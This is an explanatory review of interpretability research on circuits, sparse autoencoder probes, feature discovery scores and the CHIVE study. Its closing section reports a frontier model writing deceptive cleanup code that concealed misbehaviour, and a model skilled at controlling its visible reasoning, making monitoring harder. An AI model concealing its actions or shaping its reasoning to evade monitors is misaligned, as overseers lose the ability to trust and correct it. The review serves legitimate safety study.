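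Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a stricter standard. They split the weight matrices of a small language model into simple pieces and trained a second network to predict which pieces matter for each input. It should be possible to remove the other pieces, fully or partly, in any combination. The researchers could not test every combination, so they used random ones and ones an optimiser had chosen to do the most damage.

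Random partial removal raised the model's prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. When the optimiser searched for a harmful combination, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 with 20 steps and 40.2 with 320, so the decomposition had not met the strict standard. The result depends heavily on the effort spent looking for a failure, though Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such attacks is necessarily desirable.

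Changing the replacement value can also make a circuit fail. Bayat Makou and colleagues found their copying circuits using activations from corrupted prompts. When they used zeros instead, the circuits in the larger models fell to near-chance accuracy. With average activations, accuracy on the copying task ranged from 14 to 68 per cent across the five models. A mask fitted with zeros could fail in the same way when the replacements come from real prompts, because the parts it kept would receive activations that were absent during fitting.

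### Requiring one claim to dominate

Mahale's remedy applies to the written claim rather than the circuit. The analyst lists all the defensible settings, with a source for each, and publishes the code that turns circuits into claims. If $n_c$ of the $N$ resulting circuits support claim $c$, the analyst may file the most common claim only if

$$\max_c \frac{n_c}{N} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20, the top claim for GPT-2 Small would need a share of 95, 90 or 80 per cent. It had 41.1 per cent. Even a simplified statement with only two possible versions reached just 72.9 per cent.

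An advantage of this rule is that the regulator does not have to decide which setting is correct. But the share depends on the list of settings, just as an edge's consensus score does. If 41 of 100 settings support a claim, adding 200 similar ones that also support it raises its share to 80 per cent. Settings that fail to produce a circuit also affect the share. Each of Mahale's four metrics accounted for a quarter of the combinations, but one almost never rejected a circuit, so it supplied 52 per cent of the claims.

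A vague method can also pass the rule. Every circuit with 10,000 edges led to the same claim, so an analyst who reported only circuits of that size would have perfect agreement. But random sets of 10,000 edges also agreed perfectly. A regulator who adopted the rule should therefore also ask for the top claim's share among random circuits of the same size, and reject a filing if the share among its own circuits is no higher.

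## Dictionary features against simpler methods

Comparing a circuit with random sets of edges tests whether the search that found it did better than chance. In 2025, two groups gave sparse autoencoders a harder test by comparing them with simpler methods that already worked well. The autoencoders mostly did worse, and researchers still disagree about what that result is evidence against.

People make at least three claims for dictionary features:

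- They are the network's own units, the pieces in which it stores and processes information.
- They are readable descriptions of the activations, so a person can tell from the active features roughly what an activation contains.
- They help with practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests.

A dictionary could summarise activations in readable terms even if the network computes with quite different units. A dictionary of the network's true units might not help detect harmful requests if harmfulness is not one of those units. Failure on a practical task can therefore be strong evidence that a dictionary is not useful for that task, but almost no evidence that it has missed the network's true units.

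### Probes built from dictionary features

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better on dictionary features than on raw activations. They reasoned that a probe using a few meaningful features should overfit less than one using every number in the activation, especially when the training data are poor.

The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an address is in Manhattan. For each task they ran Gemma-2-9B, saved the layer-20 activation at the last token and passed it through a pretrained autoencoder. They then fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared this with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activation: logistic regression, regression on the principal components,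 nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

The score was AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Kantamneni and colleagues chose whichever method did best on validation data and then scored it on the test data, because picking the best of many dictionary probes by test score would have overstated their performance. They compared choosing from only the five ordinary methods with choosing from those five plus dictionary probes.

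| Condition | What they changed | Result with dictionary probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight fall in the average score |
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Unequal classes | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No meaningful improvement |
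| Unfamiliar inputs | Eight tasks with, for example, translated text | Often worse than logistic regression |

The validation data were no longer a reliable guide in the last two conditions, so the researchers compared one dictionary probe directly with logistic regression.

Dictionary features can fail on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not activate on the French phrase.

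An earlier study by Anthropic found a slight advantage for dictionary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may explain it. In their own tests, dictionary probes beat ordinary ones on 2.2 per cent of tasks when both used only the last token. When the dictionary probes could use features from the whole prompt, they did better on 19.6 per cent of tasks. That figure fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt, through a simple attention mechanism.

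Features did help the researchers find mistakes in their data. One feature for ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with the labels in a standard grammar dataset, and a majority vote of three language models suggested that 25 per cent of the labels were wrong. Another feature showed that AI-written texts in a different dataset tended to end with a full stop and human-written ones with a space. Ordinary logistic regression also revealed both problems.

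### Google DeepMind's result

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, reported a similar failure the same year. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They trained probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous question contains.

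A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single dictionary feature could not fit the training set. Probes with about 20 features fit it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar data. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also used features to clean their data. One of the best features for separating harmless from harmful requests was a question-mark detector, because only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing this imbalance presumably helped the linear probe too, so the final comparison understates what the features contributed.

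The team decided to give less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, though it did not call them useless. Other groups had reported poor results on steering and on removing dangerous knowledge, and the team thought a major advance should have produced more clear successes by then. This argument is reasonable and rests on many results rather than a single failure, but the two probing studies are less independent than they look. They have two authors in common, use the same family of ready-made dictionaries, and study layer 20 of closely related models, although Kantamneni and colleagues also repeated their main results on Llama-3.1-8B.

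### What a perfect dictionary would do

Critics replied that even a perfect dictionary, with every feature readable and nothing missing, might not produce better probes. They argued that the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Harmful intent, for example, might depend on dozens of the network's units at once, and a probe restricted to 20 of them would then do badly.

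The researchers who ran the tests partly agree. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that a model's true features might help probes only mildly, and Smith and colleagues became unsure whether an ideal autoencoder should outperform an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data. The DeepMind test also left almost no room for improvement, because even a perfect dictionary can add less than 0.001 when an ordinary probe already scores above 0.999.

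A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* adds that using one layer for every task is unfair. A concept might need only a few features at layer 12 but many at layer 20, which would hurt a 16-feature probe much more than an ordinary one. This objection is somewhat convincing, because Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the ordinary methods did best there.

How much the result should change our views depends on how likely it was under each claim. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the differences between the rows.

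| Claim | Chance of no improvement if the claim is true | If it is false | Belief, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features are the network's own units | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Features are readable descriptions | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Features improve probes in difficult conditions | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Features help with some practical task | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |

So the critics are right that the failure of dictionary features to *beat* ordinary probes is weak evidence about the network's units. It is strong evidence only against the narrow claim that the experiments tested directly.

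But that reply does not apply to one of DeepMind's experiments. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the autoencoder's full reconstruction of each activation, which does not require harmful intent to depend on a few features. If the dictionary were complete, the reconstruction would equal the activation, and these probes would perform as well as probes trained on the original activations. Their AUC was only 0.002 lower on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar data, or 0.039 lower with the retrained autoencoder. The dictionary had therefore lost some information that is useful for recognising harmful intent.

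This result nearly rules out the claim that the dictionary contains *all* the network's units. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the features in the dictionary are real units. If a loss like this has a probability of 0.3 when the features are real and 0.9 when they aren't, the probability that they are real falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

Another reply is that a fair test should let a person read the features and discard the irrelevant ones, which ordinary probes don't allow. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on three tasks with unfamiliar inputs, using a language model to rank eight features by relevance. On two of the tasks, keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the unfamiliar inputs had lowered it. The descriptions were not always right. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but was labeled "names of researchers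 and scientific authors". These results give a little direct evidence about readability, which the main comparison hardly tested.

Artificial data with known features are a better test of the claim about the network's own units than any practical task. On such data, Korznikov and colleagues found that most autoencoder designs recovered fewer than one in ten of the true features. Autoencoders trained on random networks also score well, which is further evidence against the claim.

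### Very large activations

Some of the trouble may come from fixable problems in how researchers train and score autoencoders. In many language models, a few of the numbers in an activation are enormous. Early layers produce these numbers, which draw later layers' attention to particular tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that, because of them, between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along a single direction.

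This makes the usual measure of reconstruction misleading. Let $w$ be the share of variance along the dominant direction. If the autoencoder rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{share of the remaining variance it misses}}{\text{share of all variance it misses}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}$$

When the dominant direction holds 99 per cent of the variance ($w = 0.99$), an autoencoder can miss 30 per cent of the rest and still explain 99.7 per cent of the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

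The dominant direction also affects which features seem important. Delisle and Tan mostly trained TopK autoencoders, which limit how many features are active but not how strong they are. Suppose an activation is (8, 0), with the dominant direction first. One feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 8 rebuilds it exactly. Two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with strength 5, also rebuild it exactly because their second components cancel. These solutions score equally on the training objective, so different runs produce different ones.

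Ablating one feature of the pair leaves (4, −3), whose second coordinate is large and meaningless. The output gets much worse, so the feature looks important. Delisle and Tan confirmed in four models that nearly all of the damage from ablating the top features came from this kind of broken cancellation, not from losing the dominant direction.

They then trained each autoencoder again from other random starting points, counting two features as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run. In the five worst-affected models, only 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features would have had no match. A researcher who ranked features by ablation damage and described the top few would mostly be describing features specific to one training run.

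A simple remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. Delisle and Tan found that this raised the share of important features that recurred from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Penalising large feature strengths also worked well.

However, these results don't overturn the probing studies' evidence against autoencoders. The distortion was weakest in the Gemma models, which supplied most of the evidence in both studies. In Gemma-2-9B, about 90 per cent of the top features recurred without any correction. Even after the correction, only 44 to 68 per cent of all features in a dictionary recurred in another run. If dictionary features were the network's own units, we would expect more of them to recur, although a dictionary too small to hold every unit might contain different ones each time.

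### Scores for finding features

Researchers usually find features by looking for those whose strength rises and falls with a behaviour, and then steer or ablate them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such scores generally cannot determine what the intervention will do. Suppose that on every natural prompt an activation has the form $(h_1, 1)$. The functions

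$$F(h) = h_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad G(h) = h_1 + 5(h_2 - 1)$$

then give the same output on all the data, so every correlation and every probe comes out the same. But raising $h_2$ by 1 leaves $F$ unchanged and raises $G$ by 5. An observer who only watches the network cannot tell which function it computes.

Guo and colleagues apply gradient attribution to the exact change that an intervention makes. For an ablation, the attribution therefore accounts for how active the feature is, which the gradient ranking in the truth-probe study did not.

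Guo and colleagues compared both approaches on four pairs of models and autoencoders. When ablating a feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, while a linear probe did so in only 17 to 35 per cent. The probe did worse than chance probably because it read only the last token. It predicted no change for features that were active elsewhere, which counted as a miss.

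In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature with the highest discovery score barely changed that probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so this feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing their results, but the averages support the same conclusion.

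If steering with dictionary features fails, the researcher may have chosen the wrong features from a good dictionary. This explanation does not apply to the probing studies, because their method of choosing features suited the task. Researchers chose features by how much their strength differed between classes, then used them to tell those classes apart.

### CHIVE

Most tests of whether internal tools help people understand a model have used models with an artificial quirk, such as a secret word that researchers trained them to hide. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system at Anthropic, CHIVE, works in four steps:

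1. It runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. A second model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case Gemma-3-27B had to explain the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrongly stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the mistake.

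Karvonen and colleagues used the measured effects of the edits as the standard, rather than the explanations, which might be wrong. Each test item was a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. True items came from edits that had changed it by at least 50 points, and false ones from edits that had changed it by at most 15. The false items were hard to dismiss, because the agent had chosen to try each of those edits. Further filters removed edits that changed several things at once or had effects that did not replicate.

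A separate AI agent then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always saw the transcript, and in some conditions it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. There were three such tools. The first was a sparse autoencoder with features that come with descriptions. The second was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The third was a natural-language autoencoder, which puts an activation into words and is trained so that a second model can rebuild the activation from those words. The table shows the AUC for three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

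| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two clearly made Gemini worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and for a reasoning model, and it did not change after an AI agent spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools.

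The predictors did take the tools' output into account. In one case, the user had not named a Twitch channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

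The tools' output nearly always described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely a causal link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output contained an explicit statement of the link for only 0.6 per cent of true claims. It contained weaker clues for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. On its own, a weaker clue has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which would raise a belief of 0.5 to 0.61. But adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction improved the AUC by just 0.001. For someone who has read the transcript, the ratio is close to 1, because the clue mostly repeats information in the transcript.

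CHIVE is therefore good evidence against using feature activations to predict which edits will change ordinary behaviour. It is much weaker evidence on whether features are the network's own units. It also gives some support to the claim about readable descriptions, since the descriptions usually mentioned the right things.

The study also excluded steering and patching, because Karvonen and colleagues reasoned that an agent allowed to intervene could come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The null result therefore applies to tools that only read activations. The highest possible score is also unknown, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit.

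Karvonen and colleagues tested a common defence of such tools, which is that they are for suggesting hypotheses rather than choosing between them. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly, and gave a plain description of each behaviour to two other models whose training data predated the publication. In at least 60 per cent of attempts, the published cause was among the first three guesses. Four cases are few, but they suggest that good hypotheses are often easy to find without looking inside the model being studied.

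### Several internal methods on a frontier model

Developers use tools that examine a model's internals mainly when they can't check the results against an edit to the transcript. Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, analyzed what the model represents internally while it misbehaves. Anthropic used dictionary features, directions associated with particular emotions, and written descriptions of activations.

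The autoencoder read activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network, according to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To find the features that mattered causally, Anthropic used gradient attribution, the kind of score that Guo and colleagues' results favour.

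Agreement among these methods would have some value as evidence. If an "avoiding suspicion" feature is active and a written description of the same activation mentions concealment, the feature is less likely to be mislabelled. But gradient attribution cannot check the dictionary independently, since it only ranks the features the dictionary already has. All three methods can also be wrong together. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, researchers often take these readings after the model has acted. A model that has just written deceptive code may represent deception because the code is in its context, whether or not it intended to deceive anyone, and every method that reads those activations would then pick up that representation.

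If the methods disagreed, the emotion directions would be the easiest to discount. A model could conceal something without representing guilt or fear, so inactive emotion directions would be weak evidence against concealment. A conflict between a feature's label and a written description would be more serious, because both are supposed to describe the content of the same activation.

Anthropic's researchers give such evidence limited weight. Karvonen and colleagues note that the company hedges most of the examples in its system cards. They also discuss the claim that a model "knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". They argue that finding a representation of concealment can be valuable in itself, but that readers will also take the claim to mean that the representation helped cause the behaviour. After CHIVE, they think causal claims based on these tools should count only as "suggestive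 evidence" until someone confirms them by changing the prompt or the activations.

They also observe that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with someone who has read only the transcript. Without one, nobody can tell how much the internal methods added. Reading the transcript alone may become less effective as models improve. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the model as among the most capable the company had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A tool that adds nothing when a transcript reveals the model's reasoning could still help when the model withholds it. CHIVE, which mostly studied coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, did not test that case.
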